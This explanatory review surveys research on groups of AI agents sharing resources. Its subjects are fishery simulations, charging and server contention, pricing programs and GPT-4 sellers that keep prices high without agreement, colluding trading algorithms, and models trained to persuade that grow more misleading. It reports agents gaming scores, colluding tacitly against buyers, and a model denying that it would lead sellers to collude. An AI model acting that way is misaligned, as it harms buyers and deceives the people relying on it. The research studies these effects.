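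Such quotas were fragile. In another test, four copies of GPT-4o had three months to establish a norm before a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The share of runs that lasted the year dropped from 53% to 33%, and the average agent's total catch fell by almost half. In some runs the group persuaded the newcomer to take less, although the group could not threaten it with a penalty.

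Piatti and colleagues also tried universalisation, which means asking "What if everybody does that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. Runs then lasted four months longer on average. However, the sentence included the actual sustainable amount, and giving agents that number may have helped more than the moral reasoning did. When the models had to choose a catch on their own, they picked a sustainable one at most 30% of the time, and those that did better on this test also kept the resource going longer. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites a related result by Nguyen and colleagues, whose agents sustained a shared pool better when they explicitly considered future consequences.

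*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025), a small replication with three runs per setting, found that GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and the newer DeepSeek-V3 kept the fishery going for the full year in every run. GPT-4o-mini lasted one month without the universalising sentence and twelve with it. When a single GPT-4o-mini was grouped with four copies of DeepSeek-V3, it overfished in the first month but then agreed to take less, and the lake survived. With two copies of GPT-4o-mini in the group, the lake survived in one run of three, and with three copies it survived in none, because the agents make their first catch before they first talk.

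Curvo and colleagues then reversed the problem, so that agents sharing a house had to remove rubbish before the house became unlivable. The mathematics was equivalent, but nearly every model now succeeded, including GPT-4o-mini without any help. The agents sometimes discussed taking turns, which they never did when fishing. People write a great deal about chore rotas, so the models may have had a familiar solution to draw on.

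Newer models still struggle to preserve a shared resource when they cannot talk. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim without communication on Qwen3.5-35B, an Alibaba model. With a plain prompt, the resource lasted 26.5% of the twelve months on average. Prompting each agent to predict the others' behaviour raised this only to 32%, and a variant that asked about their intentions lowered it to 16%. An agent that expects the others to overuse the resource has a reason to take more before they do, which is close to Hardin's reasoning.

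The resource lasted 85% of the time when a prompt had each agent recognise it as something to divide, work out shares for everyone, and take only its own. Identical agents tend to arrive at the same division, so they can follow a quota without anyone announcing it. Without the part of the prompt that identifies a contested resource, the agents divided the whole stock instead of the sustainable catch, and the resource lasted only 58% of the time.

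### Laws, fines and exile

Ostrom's communities agreed on limits and enforced them. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents write binding laws for a fishery like the one in GovSim. After each catch, five agents could talk, propose rules as short programs and vote on them, and the software enforced any rule that passed. A law could cap catches, fine offenders, move resources between agents or expel someone. Each agent needed 7 units of fish a round, and any agent that ran out of savings dropped out permanently.

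In tests of eight models released in 2025 and 2026, with a lake that could easily feed everyone, 21 of 40 groups without laws and 30 of 40 groups with laws lasted twelve rounds with nobody starving. Laws plausibly helped, but the difference could be due to chance after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made. Perhaps more surprisingly, almost half the groups without laws failed even though they could talk and had plenty of fish.

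Catch limits were the most common proposal, and voters passed about 35% of them. But catch limits could not solve the hardest version of the game, in which the lake's capacity shrank until it could supply only 28 units a round to agents that needed 35. A limit low enough to save the fish would starve some of the agents. One group in 40 succeeded in this version with laws, and none succeeded without them. The energy agents had a much easier problem, since they only had to switch off a little flexible demand.

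Expelling a member would have balanced supply and demand, and agents often proposed it. But when the preview of a law named the agent to be expelled, voters passed it only 1.6% of the time. In a controlled test with a single expulsion law, approval was 8% when the preview named an agent and 55% when the expulsion would happen in some later round. The agents were far more willing to accept an expulsion rule than to apply it to a specific agent. Letting one agent pass laws alone removed this obstacle, but only 6 of 40 groups succeeded.

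Giving the agents more time to reason raised the number of successful groups to 11 of 40, all of which succeeded by reducing their membership. Giving them a shared treasury of 100 units from the start also led to 11 successes, though the agents still had to pass laws to distribute it. All five members survived in ten of those 11 groups.

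## Devices competing for limited capacity

Agents can overload a resource with fixed capacity, such as a charging station with two plugs, or leave it idle while someone needs it. They cannot run it down as they can an energy reserve, because the same capacity is available again the next day. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) describes an experiment in which seven small language models repeatedly chose whether to request a resource that could serve only C of them. When the resource was scarce, the more sophisticated populations overloaded it more often than agents making independent random choices.

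### Requesting or holding back

The game is a version of the El Farol bar problem, named after a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), the bar counts as crowded above a threshold such as 60% of capacity. If everyone expects a quiet evening, everyone goes and the bar is crowded, so a forecast that everyone shares and acts on is wrong.

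In Johnson's version, an agent's score depends on its own choice and on the total number of requests, A:

| | Agent requests | Agent holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A ≤ C | +1 | −1 |
| A > C (overload) | −1 | +1 |

The agents know neither C nor how many of them there are. Each consists of a language model with 124 to 410 million parameters, such as GPT-2, and a number p, its disposition. The model reads the recent request totals as a string of digits and predicts the next digit. Software outside the agent converts the prediction into x, the chance that demand will fit within C. The agent then requests with probability

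$$px + (1-p)(1-x)$$

An agent with p = 1 follows the forecast, and one with p = 0 does the opposite. If x is 0.2, the first requests 20% of the time and the second 80%.

Johnson compares five levels of sophistication:

| Level | Language models | Learning | Grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical | No | No |
| 2 | Identical | Yes | No |
| 3 | Different | No | No |
| 4 | Different | Yes | No |
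| 5 | Different | Yes | Yes |

Agents that learn adjust p by trial and error. Agents that group form what Johnson calls tribes with others of similar disposition, and can later leave for a better match. Johnson calculated the results for levels 1 and 2 mathematically. For each of levels 3 to 5, there were 20 runs of 500 rounds at every value of C from 1 to 6.

### How acting together changes demand

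At level 1, each agent simply requests with probability C/N, where N is the number of agents, independently of the others. With N = 7 and C = 2 the probability is 2/7, so average demand is exactly 2. The chance of overload is 1 minus the chances of zero, one and two requests:

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{5}{7}\right)^7 - 7\cdot\tfrac{2}{7}\left(\tfrac{5}{7}\right)^6 - 21\left(\tfrac{2}{7}\right)^2\left(\tfrac{5}{7}\right)^5 \approx 1 - 0.095 - 0.266 - 0.319 = 0.32$$

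Demand therefore exceeds capacity in about 32% of rounds by chance alone.

Learning and grouping correlate the agents' choices, because agents with similar dispositions respond to the same history in the same way. If k agents always act together, they add k² times as much to the variance of demand as one agent does. Counting one agent's contribution as 1, seven independent agents contribute 7. At level 5 the agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and a loner, for which Johnson gives 3² + 3² + 1² = 19. At level 2 all seven agents can herd together, which gives 7² = 49.

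However, a larger variance does not always mean more frequent overload. The following calculation keeps every agent's request rate at 2/7 and assumes the groups are independent.

| Who acts together | Variance units | Rounds with overload | Average excess requests per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7 | 32% | 0.46 |
| Groups of 3, 3 and 1 | 19 | 49% | 0.87 |
| All seven | 49 | 29% | 1.43 |

The herd of seven causes overload slightly less often than independent agents do, but when it does, all seven agents compete for two places. Average demand equals capacity in every row, so the average number of empty places equals the average excess demand, and acting together leaves capacity unused at some times and overloads it at others.

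### The crossover at half capacity

Johnson found that the ranking of the levels reverses near C/N = 0.5. Level 1 has the least overload below that ratio, and levels 4 and 5 have the least above it, with almost none once C/N exceeds 0.6. The reversal occurred at the same ratio with 11 and 15 agents. Johnson's explanation is that a group of three is too big for a capacity of 2 but fits within a capacity of 4, even if the loner joins in. Grouping did affect overload. In populations of 15, level 5 had 11.9 percentage points less overload than level 4 at C/N = 0.40, and 8.9 points more at 0.67.

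Most of the reversal has a simpler explanation, though. The seven starting dispositions are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, so every agent that tends to follow the forecast has a counterpart that tends to do the opposite. If the models make similar forecasts, average demand starts at 3.5 whatever the capacity is. Seven fair coins have the same average, and it is easy to compare them with the weighted coins of level 1:

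| C | Overload, coins weighted to C/7 | Overload, fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The ranking reverses between C = 3 and C = 4, as it does in Johnson's experiment, without any language models, learning or groups. Johnson reports that demand at level 5 stayed around 3 to 4 even when more places were available, although learning could have moved it towards capacity. Level 1 probably does well under scarcity because its request rate is set using C and N, which the other agents don't have.

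The low overload when capacity is abundant is also less impressive than it looks, because Johnson's main measure counts overload and ignores empty places. With six places, fair coins leave an average of 2.5 empty, while the weighted coins leave only 0.3.

### Winning without getting the resource

In the most extreme case, with C = 1, level-5 agents that tended to follow their forecasts won 84.2% of the time while the system overloaded 91.5% of the time. Johnson concludes that some individuals profit greatly from collective failure. But an agent that requests capacity can win only in the 8.5% of rounds without overload, so at least about nine-tenths of these agents' wins came from holding back. An agent that never requested anything would have won every overloaded round, but such wins would do little for a car that needs charging.

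With C = 2, the group can even score higher by overloading the resource. Two requests produce two winners and five losers, whereas three produce four winners and three losers. The score is therefore a poor proxy for useful access to the resource, and some of the overload may be ordinary specification gaming that would occur even if the agents' choices were independent.

### Are larger models worse?

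Johnson cites an experiment from *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) to show that larger commercial models have the problem too. In groups of four with a capacity of two, GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models from the same companies did so in 53.8%, and agents deciding by independent fair coin flips would do so in 31.25%.

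This is weak evidence that size was the cause. Mori and Johnson warn that the runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities the prompts gave the agents. In groups of three with a capacity of one, large models prompted to be cautious overloaded the resource in 25% of rounds, while those prompted to be optimistic did so in 89%.

The score also gives agents a reason to request more than half the time. If the other three agents in a group of four flip fair coins, requesting wins half the time and holding back wins only one time in eight. The two choices are equally likely to win when everyone requests about 65% of the time, and demand then exceeds capacity in 57% of rounds. So the smaller models did about as badly as independent selfish players would, and only the larger ones did worse.

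Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, criticise the same mixing of causes and separate a model's ability from the number of agents that use it. In their game, 11 agents choose between two sides, and those on the less popular side win. One copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than ten copies of the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, though the difference could easily be noise. Six copies of Pro lost an average of 0.46 points a round, while the five copies of Flash-Lite they played against lost 0.13.

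The Pro agents' choices were correlated at about 0.25 in these mixed games, while the Flash-Lite agents' choices were almost uncorrelated. When all 11 agents used Pro, they lost 0.40 points a round, compared with 0.26 for 11 copies of Flash-Lite and about 0.25 for fair coin flips. The pilot had only one to three runs per setting, but it suggests that a capable model does worse when many competitors share it, which is another example of the monoculture problem.

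*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested 13 models in games without communication, telling each that its counterparts ran the same model. Two frontier models consistently scored above the equilibrium in two-player games, but performance dropped substantially in team games with four or more agents.

### How good news leaves a server idle

Interaction can also cause agents to use too little of a resource. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 16 agents each have one job to finish before a deadline and choose between two simulated servers. Server B can process two jobs a round. Server A is down at first and then recovers with room for six, but the status report is two rounds late, so it still lists A as unavailable.

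Agents can waste A's capacity just by believing the report. In tests where nobody had yet tried A, two models avoided it in all 1,152 decisions they made without being told that A might recover. A lone agent could make the same mistake, so the waste doesn't require interaction.

Jobs can also fail after the agents learn that A is working. In another test, nine agents had one round left, and all of them saw a record that A had just processed a job. The two servers could finish eight of the nine jobs. With Claude Haiku 5.5, all nine agents chose A in each of 24 trials, so six jobs finished, three failed and B went unused. Trusting the record was sensible, but when the other eight agents choose A, the ninth has only a two-thirds chance of finishing its job there and would be certain to finish it at B.

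The nine agents received identical prompts and could not see each other's choices, so a prompt that made one agent almost certain to choose A did the same to the others. If each had independently chosen A with probability 0.74, they would have finished 7.40 jobs on average. None of the five models Ezaki and colleagues tested reached that benchmark. Four sent nearly every request to A and finished about six jobs. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured the smaller server and finished 4.88.

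Telling Haiku's agents that nine of them were competing changed nothing. Two of the models did better with a random number in each prompt, even without instructions for using it, as long as the agents received different numbers. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol finished 7.25 jobs with different numbers, 6.00 without any, and 5.12 when all nine agents received the same number.

News that a server has recovered can even reduce the number of jobs agents finish. When server A recovered with room for only three jobs, the news lowered the number that GPT-6 Luna's agents finished from 4.71 to 3.75 out of a possible five. But the rush to A did not reduce the number finished when only six jobs remained or the agents had another round to finish. Unanimous choices are not always wasteful, so an engineer has to compare the demand at each server with its capacity and the time left.

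In the nine-agent test, the same set of decisions overloads server A by three jobs and leaves server B with room for two more. Correlated choices can therefore overload one server while leaving another underused.

### Cars, chargers and hospital devices

Johnson, who co-founded a consultancy on AI deployment, concludes from the experiment that a city with seven electric cars should give them identical cheap software if it has two charging stations, but should invest in diverse models and learning if it has five. Johnson argues that small models and small groups are realistic, because 3 to 15 devices may have to share a resource without reliable internet access.

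The group size is reasonable, but the agents are a poor guide to what better software would do. Their models only continued a string of digits, and outside code supplied the dispositions, the learning and the groups. Software in a real car could take the battery level and next journey into account. The advice to use cheap software also works only if the software has rough counts of cars and free chargers, and both change during the day.

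The choices and scores in Johnson's game fit some devices better than others. If three cars arrive at two chargers, two can charge while one waits, but in the game all three lose. A wireless channel in a hospital fits better, because simultaneous transmissions can interfere. Even there, a monitor with a critical alert gains nothing by staying silent. Real devices can also queue, reserve a slot or give priority to urgent requests. Johnson acknowledges that richer choices would be more realistic for some uses and proposes tests with physical devices.

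*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports an experiment more relevant to cars. Fifty copies of GPT-5.4-mini chose between two identical roads. Travel time on each road rose from about 20 minutes when it was nearly empty to 100 minutes when all fifty agents used it. When a daily tip named the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. Adding one sentence warning that many drivers would follow the tip sent about 96% of the agents to the other road and raised the average to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching, but few did.

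More reasoning had mixed effects. It reduced GPT-5.4-mini's average under the warning from about 92 minutes to 70–75. The newer GPT-6 Luna, however, crowded onto one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning.

Six groups of 20 people who saw the same tip and warning did much better, averaging 62 minutes, close to the 60 minutes of a perfectly even split. Some consistently followed the tip and others consistently avoided it, which kept the roads balanced. In mixed groups of 15 agents and five people, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80.

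## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

The two bookselling programs pushed their prices so high that neither could expect a sale. Programs that learn from their own profits can earn their owners more by settling on prices well above the competitive level but still low enough that customers pay them. Economists have produced this result many times in simulations, and there is some evidence of it at German petrol stations. Economists disagree about how the programs do it, which matters because competition law mostly depends on finding an agreement, and these programs never make one.

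### Competitive, monopoly and collusive prices

Suppose two sellers offer similar products that cost $1 each to make. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used such a market for the founding experiment in this field, and many later studies copied it. Scaled to 100 customers a round, the first seller's sales are

$$q_1 = 100 \times \frac{e^{4(2-p_1)}}{e^{4(2-p_1)} + e^{4(2-p_2)} + 1}$$

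where the 1 in the denominator stands for the option of buying nothing. The table gives each seller's profit per round, with prices rounded to the cent.

| First seller's price | Second seller's price | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $1.47 | $22.29 | $22.29 |
| $1.92 | $1.92 | $33.75 | $33.75 |
| $1.66 | $1.92 | $41.17 | $19.99 |

When both sellers charge $1.47, neither can earn more by changing its price alone. This equilibrium is the competitive price. It is above cost because some customers prefer one product and will pay a little extra for it. A company that owned both products would charge $1.92, the monopoly price.

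When two separate sellers both charge $1.92, each has a reason to cut its price to $1.66, which earns it an extra $7.42 until the other responds. But if the other responds with a price war, in which both charge $1.47 for one round before returning to $1.92, the seller that cut its price loses $11.46 in that round. The cut is worthwhile only if the seller cares much less about the next round than about the current one. Economists usually reserve "collusion" for high prices that sellers sustain this way, by rewarding restraint and punishing price cuts, but many computer scientists use it for any price above the competitive level that programs reach by themselves.

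### How a program learns not to undercut

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with an estimate of the future profit from charging each price in each situation. A situation consists of the two prices from the previous round. With 15 possible prices there are 225 situations and 3,375 estimates. After every round the program adjusts the one estimate it has just tested:

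$$\text{new} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{old} + \alpha\,(\text{profit} + \delta \times \text{best estimate in the new situation})$$

In the main experiment, the learning rate (α) is 0.15 and the weight on the next round (δ) is 0.95. The programs start by choosing prices at random and do so less often as they learn.

With the figures above, charging $1.92 forever is worth 33.75 ÷ 0.05, or $675. Undercutting once is worth $682 if the rival ignores it, but only about $672 if one round of competitive prices follows. If the rival responds this way, a program that has tried undercutting often enough will give it a lower value in its table than staying at $1.92, even though nothing in either program refers to threats or cooperation. The rival has a reason to respond, because a seller that stays at $1.92 while the other charges $1.66 earns less than it would if both charged $1.47.

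Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 pairs of programs until neither had changed its strategy for 100,000 rounds. They measured the result with the profit gain:

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi_{\text{competitive}}}{\pi_{\text{monopoly}} - \pi_{\text{competitive}}}$$

The profit measure is 0 at competitive profits and 1 at monopoly profits. It averaged 0.85, or about $32 a round for each seller instead of the competitive $22. The average fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

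High profits alone don't show that the programs punish price cuts, so Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for one round, then let both play normally. The other program lowered its price too. For example, when both had been charging $1.78, it dropped to about $1.54. In most cases, both were back at their old prices after five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small cut, both programs went even lower before raising their prices again, which Calvano and colleagues think would be hard to explain if prices were just drifting back to a stable level.

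The researchers also removed the conditions that punishment depends on. Programs with no memory of past prices could not respond to a price cut and made only modest gains. Programs that gave the next round's profit a weight of 0.35 had a profit gain of 0.16, though up to about 0.12 of that could come from rounding the competitive price up to the nearest allowed price.

### German petrol stations

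Firms seldom disclose how their pricing software works, so *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studies petrol prices in Germany, where stations must report every price change to a public authority in real time. Learning software became widely available there in 2017.

No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the team looked for sudden changes in behaviour. In a summary article, team members Clark and Ershov (2023) describe four signs: how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. The team counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these shifted within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the shifts came in the summer of 2017, which fits the timing of the software's release.

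Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from others in other ways, such as having better managers. To account for this, the team predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, assuming that conditions at one station do not affect head office's decision to support new software. Using this method, they estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%.

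The increase came from stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% if all adopted pricing algorithms, and did not rise if only some did. In an earlier version of the study, Assad and colleagues found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a two-station market had adopted them. By then each station was also more likely to match the other's price cuts immediately, but no more likely to match its increases.

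If undercutting is profitable only until the rival responds, it makes sense that both stations need to adopt the software. A station gains almost nothing by undercutting a rival whose software matches the cut within minutes. But if only one station has the software, it can still profit by undercutting a rival whose manager checks prices twice a day.

This is the best evidence from a real market, but it is indirect. A station could change its pricing in two of the four ways without buying any software. Many German stations also adopted software from one supplier, a2i Systems, according to Harrington (2024). Two stations using the same program might keep prices high because of its design, without their programs learning anything about each other. Clark and Ershov say the data don't show which stations share a supplier, and they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any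 software firm or petrol brand.

### Sellers built on language models

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, kept the same market but replaced the Q-learning programs with copies of GPT-4. Each copy saw prices and its own sales from up to 100 previous rounds, and wrote plans for itself to read in the next round. Each was instructed to maximise its user's long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation or retaliation in the prompt. The copies could communicate only through their prices.

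Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that both instruct the model to explore different strategies. The first repeats an instruction not to undermine profitability. The second allows risky experiments and includes a statement that a price below the competitor's typically sells more. In 21 runs with each prompt, prices ended above the competitive level, but the first prompt led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. The average price with the second was $1.69. A merchant could easily choose either prompt without expecting it to affect competition.

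One reason for the difference may be that the models' written plans mentioned avoiding price wars more often under the first prompt. To test whether such sentences influence prices, Fish and colleagues returned to early rounds, replaced the model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, deleted its other notes, and had it choose prices again. Its prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Inserting a sentence about undercutting instead lowered prices by about as much. Planning to avoid price wars therefore seems to contribute to the high prices, but an effect of this size leaves most of the markup unexplained.

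Telling the model to prefer early profits to later ones should make price wars less of a deterrent. When Fish and colleagues added this instruction to the second prompt, the average price hardly changed, and the model's plans mentioned price wars more often. They suggest that any mention of the future may have made the model think more about the future.

They repeated the experiment with the first prompt in February 2026, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with reasoning set to high. The average price was $1.79 and the average profit $27.19, a profit gain of about 0.43. Profits were lower than with GPT-4 but still far above the competitive level.

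Language models can also avoid competing on price. The 2026 review *Institutional AI* reports that companies run by language models have divided markets between them, each specialising in different goods, without communicating directly. It also describes a 2026 study by Affonso in which online platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that exploit the biases of AI shopping assistants. In that study, the sellers' partner is the platform rather than a competitor.

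### Speculators that hold back

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) found a similar pattern in a simulated financial market. Several speculators know something about the value of an asset that other investors don't. If one of them buys a lot, the price rises and reveals some of this information. Trading heavily is equivalent to cutting a price, because each speculator would like to do it while the others hold back, but most of the profit disappears if they all do it.

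Speculators controlled by reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning, learned to hold back their trading and earned more than they would have under competition. In one of the two mechanisms Dou and colleagues identify, an unusual price leads the programs to trade heavily for a while, which punishes any program that stopped holding back. This works only if there is little random trading, because otherwise a program can't tell a rival's large order from random trades.

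In noisier markets the cause is a bias in learning. A program that trades heavily and loses money by chance lowers its estimate of that strategy's profit and may never try it again, in which case the estimate stays too low. A lucky result does less damage, because the program repeats the strategy and corrects its estimate. Over time, the programs abandon too many aggressive strategies. Prices then contain less information, and other investors may find it harder to trade. In an earlier version of their paper, Dou and colleagues attribute the harm to "both artificial intelligence and stupidity".

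Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper itself says there is none. This objection to the word is fair, and a court may well agree, but it doesn't affect the finding about profits. *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, October 2026) reports newer work by Dou and Goldstein on how AI speculators could together manipulate investors who buy because prices are rising.

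### Slow learning and unfamiliar rivals

Q-learning takes far too long to train in a real shop. At one midpoint setting, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed 850,000 rounds on average, or about eight years at five minutes a round. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) states that there is no evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning for pricing.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before learning is complete, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation first. But a program trained that way will meet a rival it has never played. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs from different sessions, the profit gain dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered to a somewhat lower level than before in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Even this shorter period could mean months of poor profits for a real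 shop.

The objection about speed is much weaker for language models, which reached high prices within 300 rounds without any special training. They also handled random changes in demand and products of unequal quality. When one seller used the first prompt and its rival used the second, both still charged more than the competitive price.

However, the seller with the second prompt earned more. An owner who noticed this might switch prompts, and if both owners did, prices would fall, though not to the competitive level. Both sellers ran on GPT-4, so the test shows little about rivals using models from different companies.

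### Punishment or failed learning?

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to the founding experiment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs in the same market and confirmed both the high prices and the response to a forced price cut. Then they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, the other program lowered its price, much as it had after a cut, and prices then recovered as before. A seller trying to deter undercutting has no obvious reason to cut its price when its rival raises its own.

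Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also found that in 914 pairs, prices eventually returned to the same resting point from every possible starting combination. Calvano and colleagues had reported almost the same result for 92% of their sessions and took it as a sign that the programs resume cooperation after any disturbance. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that if prices return from any starting point, their return after a forced cut is no evidence that the programs were punishing the cut.

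The two studies disagree more sharply about whether undercutting is profitable. The standard forced price cut lost money in 92% of the newer study's pairs, but the best possible sequence of prices against the same partner would have raised profit by 17.5% on average. On this view, the programs keep prices high because they have never found the better strategy. Calvano and colleagues found that about half of their pairs were in equilibrium, with an average loss of just 0.2% from imperfect choices. The newer study trained its programs differently, using a fixed number of rounds and regularly restarting the game. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reran their tests under the original procedure with only five pairs, so the 17.5% is better evidence about their own programs than about the earlier ones.

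In experiments by Hansen and colleagues, programs with no ability to punish still reached high prices. In work by Asker and colleagues, short-sighted programs priced competitively once they also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged. Both results point to poor learning as the cause of the high prices and make it unlikely that punishment is necessary for them, though it may still help sustain them in some cases.

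High prices harm buyers whatever strategies produce them, as Abada and colleagues argue (quoted in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*). But the strategies affect how long the harm is likely to last. If prices are high because a program has missed a profitable price cut, a better program will eventually find it, but high prices that depend on a credible threat of retaliation could survive any improvement in the software.

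### Why the owners have no reason to complain

The sellers here do well, whereas in a crash or a depleted commons at least some of the agents damage their own goals. In the two-seller example, the sellers together earn $23 more a round at the monopoly price than at the competitive price. Buyers lose about $39 a round under the standard formula for this kind of demand, partly because they pay higher prices and partly because some of them stop buying.

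Because the sellers gain from high prices, an owner who checks the accounts will see a program that does what it should, and will have no incentive to fix it. Making prices public doesn't necessarily help. Germany began publishing petrol prices in 2013, partly because its authorities were worried about tacit collusion, meaning coordination without an agreement. The published prices help drivers find cheap petrol, but they also give pricing software a complete record of what every rival charges.

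### High prices without an agreement

Competition law generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to fix prices, but it generally allows a seller to observe a rival's price and independently decide to match it. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that high prices set by programs that never communicate are therefore generally lawful too. American cases have involved actual or alleged coordination between competitors. In the Topkins case, people selling posters on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote code to carry out the agreement. In the lawsuits against RealPage, whose software recommends rents, tenants accuse landlords of coordinating through a shared supplier.

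This leniency exists partly because courts can't easily tell whether high prices result from coordination or from costs or demand, and they can't inspect a manager's private pricing rule. Economists also long thought that coordination without communication was very difficult, especially among more than a few sellers.

The law was basically the same in 2026. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January of that year, covers pricing software that competitors share but still requires an agreement or coercion. In a May speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." His warning described what the department expects of a company's compliance programme and did not make independent price matching illegal. If the sellers in Anthropic's pricing game had been real companies, their explicit deal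 on minimum prices would have been much easier to challenge under antitrust law than anything GPT-4 did in Fish and colleagues' market.

Sellers can't rule out collusion by asking the model about it. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered no. Several merchants could receive that answer, use the model in good faith and still end up with prices near the monopoly level.

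Some economists, including Harrington, would rather have the law prohibit certain pricing rules than have investigators look for communication. Calvano and colleagues suggest that investigators test a pricing program by running it in a simulation of the industry, which they could not do with a manager's intentions. However, *Learning to Charge More* points out that a test for punishment would clear programs that keep prices high without it.

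That paper also describes a 2024 proposal for a statistical audit of the data that pricing programs collect. In principle, the audit could compare a seller's earnings with what it would have earned at other prices, given its rivals' prices. If two sellers both charged $1.92, the audit would show that each earned $7.42 less per round than it could have at another price, whether a threat or poor learning kept them at $1.92.

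## Language models competing for customers, votes and attention

Buyers lose out when sellers compete too little on price, but hard competition can also harm them if it is over something they can't check, such as the claims in an advertisement. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The trained models won more often, and in most cases more of their messages were misleading or inflammatory. The title alludes to a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, which names races to the bottom after Moloch, a god said to have demanded child sacrifice (Language Log, *"Moloch's bargain"?*).

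### Two sellers and a small exaggeration

Suppose two sellers compete for 100 customers and earn $10 on each sale. If both write accurate advertisements, each makes 50 sales. If only one exaggerates, it makes 56.

| First seller | Second seller | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | $500 | $500 |
| Exaggerated | Accurate | $560 | $440 |
| Exaggerated | Exaggerated | $500 | $500 |

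Exaggerating earns a seller $60 more whatever the other does, so both exaggerate, and each is back at $500. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players would now be worse off than when they started, but here only the buyers are. If accurate advertisements help 80 of the 100 customers find the product that suits them better, and exaggerated ones help only 65, then 15 more customers buy the wrong product, which wouldn't show up in either seller's accounts.

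A seller without a rival may also gain by exaggerating, because it may persuade people to buy who would otherwise buy nothing. But it can stay honest and keep its customers, whereas a seller whose rival exaggerates loses six customers by staying honest. Rivalry can also make the exaggeration grow, because once both sellers exaggerate, a slightly bolder claim may again win one of them 56 customers. Each increase in exaggeration is profitable until it adds more than $60 in refunds, fines and lost reputation.

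### Three simulated markets

El and Zou trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. In the sales market, a model read the Amazon description of an electronic product and wrote a one-paragraph pitch. In the election, it turned a congressional candidate's biography into a short campaign speech. On social media, it turned a news article into a post designed to get likes. Each market had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. In every prompt, El and Zou asked for persuasive writing that stayed faithful to the source.

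OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated the audience by playing 20 characters, each described in a short biography. Each character read two messages, wrote down its thoughts and chose one of the messages. The characters did not see the source material for the messages, so they couldn't tell invented details from real ones.

In training, a model wrote two messages about the same item, and the audience voted between them. In the simpler method, rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the winning message and the reasoning that preceded it. The other method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what each character in the audience had thought, which could help it learn which parts of a message had worked. Neither method scored truthfulness. The prompt still included an instruction to stay faithful, but if an unfaithful message won, the model learned to imitate it.

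### More wins, and usually more harmful content

After training, each model competed against its untrained version on the test items, and GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback. A trained model that did no better than its untrained version would be chosen 50% of the time.

| Market and type of content | Model | Choices won by trained model | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
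|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
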